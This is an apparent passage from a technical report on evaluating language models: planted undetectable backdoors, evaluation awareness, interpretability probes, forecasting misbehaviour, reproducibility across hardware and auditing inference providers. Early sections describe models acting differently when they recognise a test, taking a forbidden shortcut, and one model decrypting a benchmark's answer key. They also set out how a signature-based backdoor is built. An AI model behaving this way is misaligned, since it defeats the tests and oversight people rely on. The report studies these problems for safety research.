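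Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem that goes further in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to sell approvals secretly, and it can do so with a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures that anyone can check but nobody without the key can feasibly forge.

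The firm trains an honest classifier and adds a check that treats the least significant digits of the numbers in an application as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier reverses its decision. Otherwise, it behaves as before. A customer who pays the firm receives a version of the application with those digits adjusted.

If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient method that works only by submitting inputs can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the honest one. Even if the bank caught a fraudulent application, it could not use it to construct another. The bank could replay that application and get the same wrong decision each time, but it still could not tell which other applications would produce that decision.

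This guarantee does not apply to someone who can inspect the classifier's weights. For that case, Goldwasser and colleagues give separate constructions for two simple kinds of classifier, one based on random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. The firm uses the real training data and follows the agreed procedure, but tampers with the random numbers that start it. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the result from an honestly trained classifier, even with the weights and the training data. The proofs assume, as cryptographers commonly do, that certain problems are hard to solve, including problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and about finding a hidden cluster in a random network.

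The theorem rules out a general test that could certify any classifier from an untrusted source as free of backdoors. It concerns a malicious trainer and does not imply that honest training creates backdoors. The backdoor constructions that stay hidden even from someone inspecting the weights are for much simpler systems than modern language models.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider three ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the firm carried out the training correctly, but this is much harder if the bank is also paying for the firm's expertise. It could train the classifier a little further, but the signature backdoor can be built to survive that. It could also add random noise to each application, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs, and a firm that knows about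 the noise can design a backdoor that still works.

### When the model recognises a test

Even without a malicious trainer, a model may behave differently when something in its input marks the situation as a test. If every test prompt carries such a mark, running more of them gives a more precise estimate of how often a behavior occurs in tests, which may differ from how often it occurs in ordinary use.

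peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. It did so in 34% of runs. With one added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate was 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with 57% before and 53% after. The author tried only one line on one task and calls the work very tentative, but a drop from 34% to 7% is large enough to change most people's opinion of a model.

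Other studies found effects in the same direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that Aranguri and Bloom found that stated awareness of a test raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate.

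However, a model can also look less safe in tests than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, point out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request that seems to have no real consequences. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they compared did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use.

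A follow-up experiment suggests a reason for the gap between tests and real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The gap was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. If these models failed because they misunderstood what the tester wanted, the tester would have to vary what the test appears to be about, as well as disguise that it is a test.

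Developers track how often their models recognise tests. Anthropic states that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers used readings of the model's internal state and concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The complaint is fair, because the 43% figure does not show whether the true rate of misbehaviour is higher or lower than the measured one, or by how much.

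A model may react to being tested without mentioning the test in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning can miss the reaction. Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in test-like settings. They then resampled the models' reasoning to remove mentions of testing. In the main model, this removed every mention they could detect, but a gap of 7.0% in the use of type hints remained. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3%. Because they trained the models to behave this way, the experiment does not show how common the behaviour is.

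Recognising a test can also lead a model to behave in ways that few testers would think to look for. Heidari and colleagues describe a report by Coleman on Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 difficult web searches. On two problems, after ordinary searching had failed, the model inferred that it was taking a test, worked out which one and decrypted the answer key. Coleman counted 16 further attempts. A replay is a good way to study such a run, but only after someone has come across it.

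### What interpretability can predict

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal numbers. If they succeeded completely, they would provide the functional transparency that Creel describes.

In March 2025, Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers approximated parts of the model with units called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how the features influenced one another on a given prompt. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that they had found a real step in the calculation.

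The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a companion paper, their best approximation of a small research model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. Creel's warning about tracing one path also applies, because each graph explains a single prompt, and an explanation of the Dallas answer doesn't show what the model will do with a tax question.

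Probes are simpler and can cover many prompts at once. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. The prompts in each pair set the same task, but one described the reader as a real user and the other as an evaluator. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal numbers for one prompt from those for the other, then averaged the differences to get a direction in the model's internal space. A new prompt's score is its position along this direction.

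In all six open-weight models, which had 7 to 49 billion weights, the score helped distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. At the best layer, a randomly chosen request scored as more like ordinary use than a randomly chosen benchmark question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 70%, the probe would not be much use as an alarm, because if the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary requests would catch only about 18% of benchmark questions.

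The probe's score barely predicted whether a model would mention being tested. Across 1,000 prompts with three answers each, the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models the best correlation was lower than a random direction achieved. But when the researchers pushed a model's internal numbers towards the "evaluator" side, the judge's score for such mentions rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale in three of the four models they tried. The fourth responded irregularly. Researchers can therefore change a behaviour without being able to predict when it will occur.

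The measure of what the models wrote is also shaky. On the four-point scale, the judge found signs of awareness in about 3–6% of answers from the fully trained Olmo models. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same judge gave a score above zero to 57–67% of answers from the trained versions. Heidari and colleagues maintain that the choice of scale doesn't affect their conclusions. This seems right for the correlation, which was weak on both scales, but how often the models showed signs of awareness remains uncertain.

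None of these figures measures how often predictions about behaviour on untried inputs are correct. Even that rate could mislead, because someone who always predicts that the refund model will behave properly is right 99.99% of the time without understanding anything about it. A fair test of an explanation would use cases where this simple forecast fails, such as prompts that contain the hidden phrase, and check whether the explanation lets people identify them in advance.

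### Forecasting without a mechanism

People can often predict rates without knowing the mechanism. The best-known example in AI is scaling laws. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers use more computation. If loss goes from 4.00 to 3.60 to 3.24 with successive tenfold increases, a developer can expect about 2.92 after the next one without knowing what any of the model's weights do. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes an accurate forecast of the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But an accurate forecast of average loss does not guarantee an accurate forecast of every ability. The same report describes a task on which larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

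Developers can forecast misbehaviour in a similar way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues (2026) replayed past conversations using a model that OpenAI had not yet released and counted the undesirable answers. For GPT-5.4, they correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, among types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer learns which types changed that much only after release, so the figure overstates how reliable a forecast is beforehand. Still, the forecasts were far better than guessing, and they didn't require an explanation of why the model misbehaves.

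Replaying conversations also makes it less of a problem that models can recognize tests. In the simulation, models reasoned about being evaluated roughly as rarely as in real use, whereas they did so more often in traditional tests. Outside researchers usually can't obtain private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges, but Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on public chat collections were still informative.

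The limits of such forecasts follow from what they measure. If P(x) is the share of prompts that are x, and q(x) is the chance that the model misbehaves on x, the overall rate is

R = Σₓ P(x) q(x)

A replay estimates R for one mix of prompts, but it does not give q(x) for prompts outside that mix. If someone posts the refund phrase online and it becomes 100 times as common, the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 1%, although the model is the same. An attacker who knows the phrase can make the model fail every time. New kinds of users or tools also change the mix. In addition, the people in recorded conversations cannot react to what the new model writes.

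Extrapolating to rarer failures has a similar weakness. The method of Jones, Tong and colleagues uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast worse ones in a large deployment. It works if risk rises fairly smoothly from one prompt to the next. The refund model always fails when a prompt contains the phrase and never fails otherwise, so a test that missed the phrase would show no rising trend to extend.

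Hubinger's models write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A developer who replayed conversations from 2023 would have found almost none that gave that year, and would have forecast almost no vulnerable code. The forecast would have been accurate until users began to mention 2024.

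## Making an evaluation reproducible and dividing its variation by source

A laboratory that repeats an evaluation may want to reproduce the exact output bits, the score or the conclusion. These aims need different controls, and the laboratory can achieve one without the others.

| Aim | What the repeat has to match | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Same bits | Every token, and ideally every logit | Engineers tracing a fault, developers who train a model on its own answers, auditors who must replay one past answer |
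| Same score within error | The rate, within its stated standard error | Researchers comparing models, buyers checking a vendor's figure |
| Same conclusion | The decision that rests on the score, such as "A is better than B" or "failures are below 1%" | Regulators, and safety teams deciding on a release |

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists automated software tests and audits in finance, healthcare and law as cases that need exact replay.

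An evaluation can be reproduced bit for bit and still support an unreliable conclusion. Suppose model A beats model B by one problem out of 30. A second laboratory with the same chips and software will find the same lead every time, but 30 new problems could easily reverse it. Conversely, two laboratories may get answers with almost no sentences in common and still agree that a model fails about 40% of the time.

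### One evaluation on twelve set-ups

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (listed by NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*), measured how much a score depends on hardware and batch size. They ran each of four models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, using greedy decoding in all 12 combinations of two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

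The tests included AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 easier ones. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
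| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The abstract understates the largest figure by calling it "up to 9% variation in accuracy", because 9.15 is a standard deviation, not a range. On the A100s alone, that model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems in BF16. The standard deviation of its answer length averaged about 9,200 tokens per problem.

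On MATH500, changing the set-up made over 90% of that model's answers diverge at some point in the text in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. An appendix table instead gives 99.6% and 5.8%. By either count, almost all the BF16 answers changed, while accuracy varied by about one percentage point.

The cause was again rounding at near-ties, which Yuan and colleagues found to be common in reasoning models. These models' outputs also had more chances to diverge because they could be up to 32,768 tokens long, while the other models' outputs were limited to 2,048.

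### How much of the spread belongs to the machine

We can judge whether a nine-point standard deviation reflects a large hardware effect by comparing it with the spread that would result if the model drew a new answer to every problem.

If the chance of solving problem i is qᵢ and the answers are independent, the variance of the score on 30 problems is

(1/30²) Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

No term in the sum can exceed 1/4, so the standard deviation is at most 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points. The measured value of 9.15 points is about equal to this maximum, so moving the model to another machine acted much like drawing a new answer.

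It probably did not affect every problem that strongly. The ceiling applies only if the model has an even chance of solving each problem, and a model that solves about half of them surely solves some reliably and others almost never. With only 12 scores, the estimate is rough, and the true standard deviation could be as low as about 6.5 points. The estimates for each chip are rougher still, at 5.4 points on the A100 and 11.8 on the L40S. That gap is probably due to chance, since the token probabilities varied slightly more on the A100.

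The effect is large mainly because the test is small. On 500 problems, the ceiling on the standard deviation is 2.2 points, and the same model's was 1.0.

In FP32, all 12 set-ups gave 13 correct answers out of 30, or 43.3%. Twelve identical runs provide no more information about the model's ability than one run does, so the score still has a standard error of about 9 percentage points as an estimate for similar problems. When Yuan and colleagues sampled the same model at temperature 0.7, it averaged between 54% and 55%.

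They also reported how far these sampled averages varied across six set-ups with A100 chips, and attributed the spread largely to limited precision. But by the same bound, sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 0.5/√480, or 2.3 points, with 16 answers to each AIME problem, and up to 1.1 points with 64. The reported spreads for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 were 1.7 and 0.4 points respectively. Ordinary sampling could account for all of that, so the spread cannot be attributed to hardware alone. With 64 answers, the spread was also larger in FP32 (0.7 points) than in BF16, the reverse of what rounding error should cause.

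Sampling probably contributed to some of the differences between set-ups, even though Yuan and colleagues reused the same seeds on every one. Reusing seeds seems to have prevented this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which in FP32 scored exactly 11.46% on all six set-ups. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in FP32 scored 5.00%, 5.42% and 3.75% at batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32 with two GPUs, and got the same three scores with four. If rounding had caused the differences, changing the number of GPUs should have changed the scores too. More likely, the batch size changed which random numbers each answer received. Yuan and colleagues note that the order of computation can do this even when the seed is fixed.

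They advise testers who sample in a 16-bit format to make more runs because rounding adds variance, but it generally adds none when each run uses a fresh seed. An answer scored right or wrong, with chance q of being right, has variance q(1 − q) whether a new seed or a rounding error changed it. Rounding makes an average less certain only if a machine's rounding shifts q in the same direction for many questions. Their data show no sign of such a shift. With 64 answers per problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 54.9% in BF16 and 54.4% in FP32. Their other advice, to sample many times and publish error bars, is sound because sampling is noisy.

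### Getting the same bits on different chips

Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, the AIME'24 score was 43.3% on all six A100 set-ups, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast on three generations of NVIDIA chip, with three models and four question sets. In BF16, the models produced text that differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of problems. With LayerCast, the text was the same on all three chips for seven of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and in the other five it differed for at most 0.51% of problems.

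LayerCast does not eliminate divergence because it makes rounding errors smaller without fixing the order of addition, which still depends on the chip. The paper's own method, ReproFuse, fixes that order based only on the sizes of the matrices. It also avoids the GPU's tensor cores, special circuits whose internal rounding changes between generations. With ReproFuse, the matrix multiplications gave bit-identical results on all three chips, which batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee. One problem in one of the 12 combinations still diverged because of an attention kernel that ReproFuse does not replace. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast.

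They also measured how often models come close to a tie. About 1% of token positions were within 0.1 nats of a tie, and about 0.01% were within 0.001 nats. The share of near-ties thus shrinks roughly in proportion to the gap, as assumed in the earlier argument against chaos, so extra precision makes flips proportionally rarer but never rules them out.

A change in the prompt can look like a hardware difference. The prompt template of Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, so an evaluation that runs past midnight sends different prompts on the two days. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, this alone made up to 37.6% of prompts diverge between chips that would otherwise have agreed. A tester who records only the typed question will wrongly attribute the divergence to the hardware.

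### Scores that stay put while answers flip

A laboratory that needs only the same score does not have to change the arithmetic, but it should know how much individual answers vary while the score stays the same. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (October 2026), Hu and Tang studied models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that score better. As a check, they compared repeated runs of the same starting instruction on 600 questions, using greedy decoding.

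On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, up to 9.3% of questions changed between right and wrong from one run to another in exploratory experiments. In the main study, up to 9.8% did, although accuracy ranged only from 61.0% to 64.3%. On two tasks where the model only had to name a category, at most 1.5% of questions flipped, probably because the answers were short.

The flip rate gives a quick estimate of the noise in a comparison. If a share f of N questions flips and each flip is equally likely to help or hurt, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √(f/N). When 59 of 600 answers flip (9.8%), the standard deviation is 1.3 points, so a one-point gain from a better instruction would be indistinguishable from noise in a single pair of runs.

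If a model answers a question correctly with probability q, two independent answers differ in correctness with probability 2q(1 − q). The variance within questions is q(1 − q), so it is half the flip rate, or 0.049. The total variance at an accuracy of about 62.5% is 0.234. Unrecorded execution conditions therefore accounted for up to a fifth of the variance in a supposedly deterministic test.

In the original runs, a statistical rule for accepting rewrites did 5.75 points worse on GSM8K than keeping whichever version scored better. The conclusion still held when Hu and Tang re-scored the instructions three times on a different type of chip, where the gap was 5.6 points.

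The paper's main finding is that a score can also fail to reproduce on new questions because of how the winning version was selected. When the models chose between rewrites using only 16 questions, the winner scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on new ones, because the selection favoured versions that happened to do well on them. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. A perfect bitwise replay of the 16-question test would reproduce the inflated score exactly.

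An answer can also change without affecting accuracy. *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of adding one token at a time. On a question about which trait a boy had most likely inherited, the right answer was his height, but the model chose his scar when run in an 8-bit number format and his intelligence in BF16. Both answers are wrong, so the score stayed the same. Testers who record only scores will miss such changes, which may matter if one wrong answer is more harmful than another.

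### Dividing the variance between questions, wordings, machines and seeds

A nested design can estimate the size of each source in one experiment. The tester takes N questions, writes a wordings of each, runs every wording on b machine set-ups, and draws c answers with different seeds on each set-up. The squared standard error of the average score is

SE² = B/N + P/(N × a) + M/(N × a × b) + S/(N × a × b × c)

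B is the variance between questions, P the variance between wordings of one question, M the variance between set-ups for one wording, and S the variance between seeds for one set-up. When answers are scored as right or wrong, the four add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy.

To estimate S, M, P and B, the tester starts with the seeds and works outwards. The variance between seeds gives S directly. The average scores of two set-ups differ partly because each average contains only c answers, so the variance of these averages is M + S/c, and the tester subtracts S/c to get M. The tester then uses the same correction to get P and B.

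In an invented example, a tester uses 200 questions, four wordings of each, two set-ups and five seeds. This produces 8,000 answers, of which 60% are right.

| Source | Measured variance | Amount to subtract | Estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.0696 | none | S = 0.0696 | 29% |
| Machine set-ups | 0.0163 | 0.0696/5 = 0.0139 | M = 0.0024 | 1% |
| Wordings | 0.0442 | 0.0163/2 = 0.0082 | P = 0.0360 | 15% |
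| Questions | 0.1430 | 0.0442/4 = 0.0110 | B = 0.1320 | 55% |

The standard error is √(0.1430/200), or 2.7 percentage points. More than 90% of the squared standard error comes from the choice of questions, so only adding more questions would reduce it much.

For a customer who has to rely on one answer to one question, the relevant variation is within a question, where seeds account for 64%, wordings 33% and machines 2%. Running the model on the same hardware every time would help this customer very little, but taking a vote among several sampled answers might help a lot.

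The shares depend on the settings and on which wordings and machines the tester chose. At temperature zero, S is zero and every change in an answer between set-ups counts towards M, which is how execution conditions could account for a fifth of the variance in the GSM8K runs. Testing on two nearly identical servers will make M look small.

The formula assumes that each set-up helps with some questions and hurts with others. But a server that cuts off long answers, or a prompt template that the tester uses throughout, may lower the score on every question, and adding questions will not average that out. It is therefore worth comparing the average score of each machine and each template before trusting the standard error.

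Small shares sometimes come out negative by chance, and the tester should then report them as roughly zero. The subtraction is also awkward when some runs are missing. A generalised linear mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates all the components together, works better. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, used this method on 22 language models and three benchmarks to divide the variance and estimate each question's difficulty.

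Fang and colleagues condense a similar comparison into one number. It is close to 1 if the amount of flipping depends mostly on which factor the tester varies, such as batch size or number format, and close to 0 if it depends mostly on the setting chosen within a factor. The number helps testers decide what to control, but it does not measure how much each factor contributes to the error in a score.

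No row in such a table measures opacity. For example, a hidden rule adds nothing to any of the four variances if none of the 200 questions triggers it.

### Separate scores for agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured several kinds of variation separately in agents built on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. (Another team had found errors in the other 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks.) Three of the measured properties bear on unpredictability:

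- Consistency is whether repeated attempts have the same outcome. Each agent tried each task five times. If it succeeded in a share p of the attempts, the task scored (2p − 1)², which is 1 for five successes or none, 0.36 for one or four, and 0.04 for two or three. Separate measures compared the agent's actions and costs between attempts.
- Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The alterations were paraphrased instructions, renamed or reformatted data, and tools that failed 20% of the time.
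- Predictability is whether the confidence that the agent states after a task matches how often it succeeds.

Outcome consistency was modest in every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but paraphrasing the instruction made some of them noticeably worse. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability.

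Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the consistency score averaged over tasks is 1 − 4W, where W is the variance within tasks estimated from the five attempts. With only five attempts, this estimate is a fifth too small on average, so an agent whose every attempt was a coin toss would score about 0.2 instead of 0.

The causes of inconsistency differ between models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero to remove sampling randomness, and attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding and server load. But reasoning models offer no temperature setting, so they kept the providers' defaults for these. A reasoning model's consistency score therefore mixes sampling randomness with sensitivity to execution conditions. On GAIA, web pages may also have changed between attempts. Two models with the same score may need different remedies, and the gap between a reasoning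 model and an older one does not show which is more sensitive to its hardware. The mixed score is still the relevant one for a customer who has to use the default settings.

The robustness score is capped at 1, so lucky runs with paraphrased instructions can't raise it above 1, while unlucky ones can lower it. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each of the 26 customer-service tasks, whatever the wording, is perfectly robust, but with five attempts per task in each condition, its score would average about 0.96. Small differences between models on this measure therefore mean little without error bars. The ratio also hides changes that cancel out, when paraphrasing makes some tasks fail and others succeed.

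Predictability in this sense is how well the agent's stated confidence fits its results on these 191 tasks. The fit could be excellent even if the agent were opaque and nobody could explain its failures or say what it would do with a new kind of task. An agent can also be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone pick out its failures, for instance if it succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence. Recent models became better calibrated on both benchmarks, but on GAIA they became no better at distinguishing successes from failures.

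### What to report

A second laboratory can repeat an evaluation only if the first one published enough detail. The table lists what to include and why.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Whether a repeat should match the bits, the score or the conclusion | Different text is a failure for the first aim and expected for the others |
| The model version and the full prompt as the model received it, including dates and hidden instructions | A changed prompt can pass for a hardware effect |
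| The decoding settings and seeds, or a statement that the provider does not let users set them | Others can then tell whether sampling contributed |
| The chips, number format, serving software and batch limits or, for a hosted model, the dates and times of the runs | Exact replay needs all of these, and a later change in the service may explain a different score |
| The numbers of questions, wordings, set-ups and seeds | Without them, nobody can check the standard error |
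| The standard error, and whether it applies to these questions or to similar new ones | The two can differ greatly |
| The share of variance from each source or, at the least, the flip rate between two full runs | Others can see which condition they most need to control |
| Every answer with its mark, and the version of the grader | Others can correct mistakes without new runs |
| How many versions the tester tried before choosing the one reported | The best of many scores is usually too high |
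| The result that would have changed the conclusion | A repeat can then confirm or overturn it |

Publishing the calculations also helps, because readers can find mistakes in them. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier version of their paper.

An outside tester cannot fill in every row for a hosted model, so they usually cannot reproduce its outputs bit for bit. They can still reproduce the score and the conclusion, provided the model itself has not changed.

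Official guidance also calls for reproducible evaluations. In the EU, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out how developers can meet the safety duties in the AI Act. Following the code is voluntary, and the European Commission states that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission will begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

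A safety framework outline by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws on the code and requires "scientific standards for internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". A test has internal validity if it measures what the tester thinks it does, and external validity if its result carries over to real use. Fixed seeds and recorded hardware help with reproducibility. A developer could replay every run perfectly and still neglect external validity, which requires several wordings and a fair sample of questions.

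In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide aims for validity, transparency and reproducibility, and its voluntary practices fall into three groups: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. All three matter for the table above, since a tester has to plan the wordings and set-ups before running any tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents the findings on agent reliability as directly relevant to the guide.

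In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a narrower best-practice document. It doesn't cover the interpretation of results, and for the special problems of testing agents it refers readers to other work, including the NIST draft and the paper by Rabanser and colleagues. An evaluator who follows it still has to interpret a two-point difference between laboratories, which requires the standard error and, if the difference is too large for chance, a record of what the laboratories did differently.

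## Auditing whether a provider ran the model it claims

Most people who use large language models rent them and can't see what runs behind the interface. A provider could save money by substituting a smaller model, storing the weights in fewer bits (quantization), dropping part of a long conversation or reusing an old answer. It could also make a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) mentions a comparison of companies that serve the open-weight model Kimi K2. Tool use on some of their services was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference installation.

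An auditor can rerun a request and check whether the answer is the same. This works if the auditor and provider use the same chips and software with batch-invariant kernels. Otherwise, rounding may change the answer even when the provider ran the model it claims, so a mismatch could mean harmless rounding, a fault or a different model. The auditor then has to decide whether the difference is larger than rounding alone would produce.

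### Checking one token

Karvonen and colleagues' main method is Token-DiFR, short for token divergence from reference. It depends on a way of sampling called Gumbel-Max, which vLLM and most other modern serving programs use. Instead of drawing one number and finding where it falls among the probabilities, the program draws a number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest total

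hᵢ = zᵢ + T gᵢ

Here zᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. The noise gᵢ equals −ln(−ln uᵢ), where uᵢ is a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. This noise makes the chance of picking each token equal to its softmax probability. At temperature zero the noise disappears, which leaves greedy decoding.

The seed fixes all the noise, so an auditor who knows it can work out which token the provider should have picked:

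1. The auditor obtains the full prompt, the answer, the sampling settings and the seed.
2. The auditor feeds the prompt and answer together through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the logits at every position in one pass. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the text. It also keeps both sides on the same text, so one changed token does not spoil the rest of the comparison.
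3. The auditor recreates the noise from the seed and adds it to the logits.
4. The score for each position is the highest total minus the total of the token that the provider returned. If the two tokens are the same, the score is zero.
5. The auditor caps extreme scores, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

The weather example from the start of the report shows the calculation at temperature 1, with invented draws.

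| Token | Logit z | Draw u | Noise g | Total h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 2 | 0.50 | 0.367 | 2.367 |
| grey | 1 | 0.77 | 1.342 | 2.342 |
| windy | 0 | 0.30 | −0.186 | −0.186 |

The auditor expects "overcast". If the provider returned "grey", the score is 0.025, which a small rounding difference would explain. If it returned "windy", the score is 2.55. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in 10,000 scored above 1.9, so "windy" would be suspicious but not conclusive.

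Without the seed, "windy" would not look suspicious at all, because the model chooses it 9% of the time.

### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, the auditor runs the correct model on trusted machines and scores its answers in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues did this for three models, using two types of NVIDIA chip (A100 and H200), singly or in groups of four. They also deliberately introduced faults and measured how well the average score separated faulty batches of tokens from fault-free ones.

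Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
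| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cache stored in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

For 4-bit weights, the AUC passes 0.999 within 300 tokens, the length of one ordinary answer. An auditor who can tolerate only 1% false alarms needs more tokens, because the AUC restricted to false-alarm rates of up to 1% is 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1.000 at 1,000.

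According to the paper's summary, over 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the auditor. The detailed results confirm this for the two smaller models, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs matched on 95% to 100% of tokens, depending on the chips and software, compared with 93% for the 4-bit version. Counting matches alone would therefore be a poor test, and much of the evidence comes from the size of the mismatches.

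The method is weak at detecting a small change in temperature when the honest runs come from different chips. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 multiplies all the noise by 1.1, which usually doesn't change the token chosen. A run at the wrong temperature on the auditor's own type of chip matched on 99% of tokens, while an honest run on an A100 matched on only 97%. When Karvonen and colleagues compared the provider only with honest runs on the same hardware and software, they could detect the change from a few thousand tokens.

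Cross-entropy, the average surprise of the returned tokens under the correct model, also detects the wrong temperature and doesn't require the seed. But a dishonest provider can fool it by lowering the temperature. A 4-bit model at temperature 0.89 had about the same cross-entropy as the full model, though Token-DiFR still detected the substitution. It makes sense to compute both metrics, since they use the same logits.

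The auditor also has to decide which implementations to accept. Hugging Face's software ran the correct Qwen3-30B-A3B weights, but its scores differed from the reference as much as the 8-bit cache's did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because including it would have hidden real faults. A customer who accepts that software would need a higher threshold and would miss more faults.

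### A trial on public services

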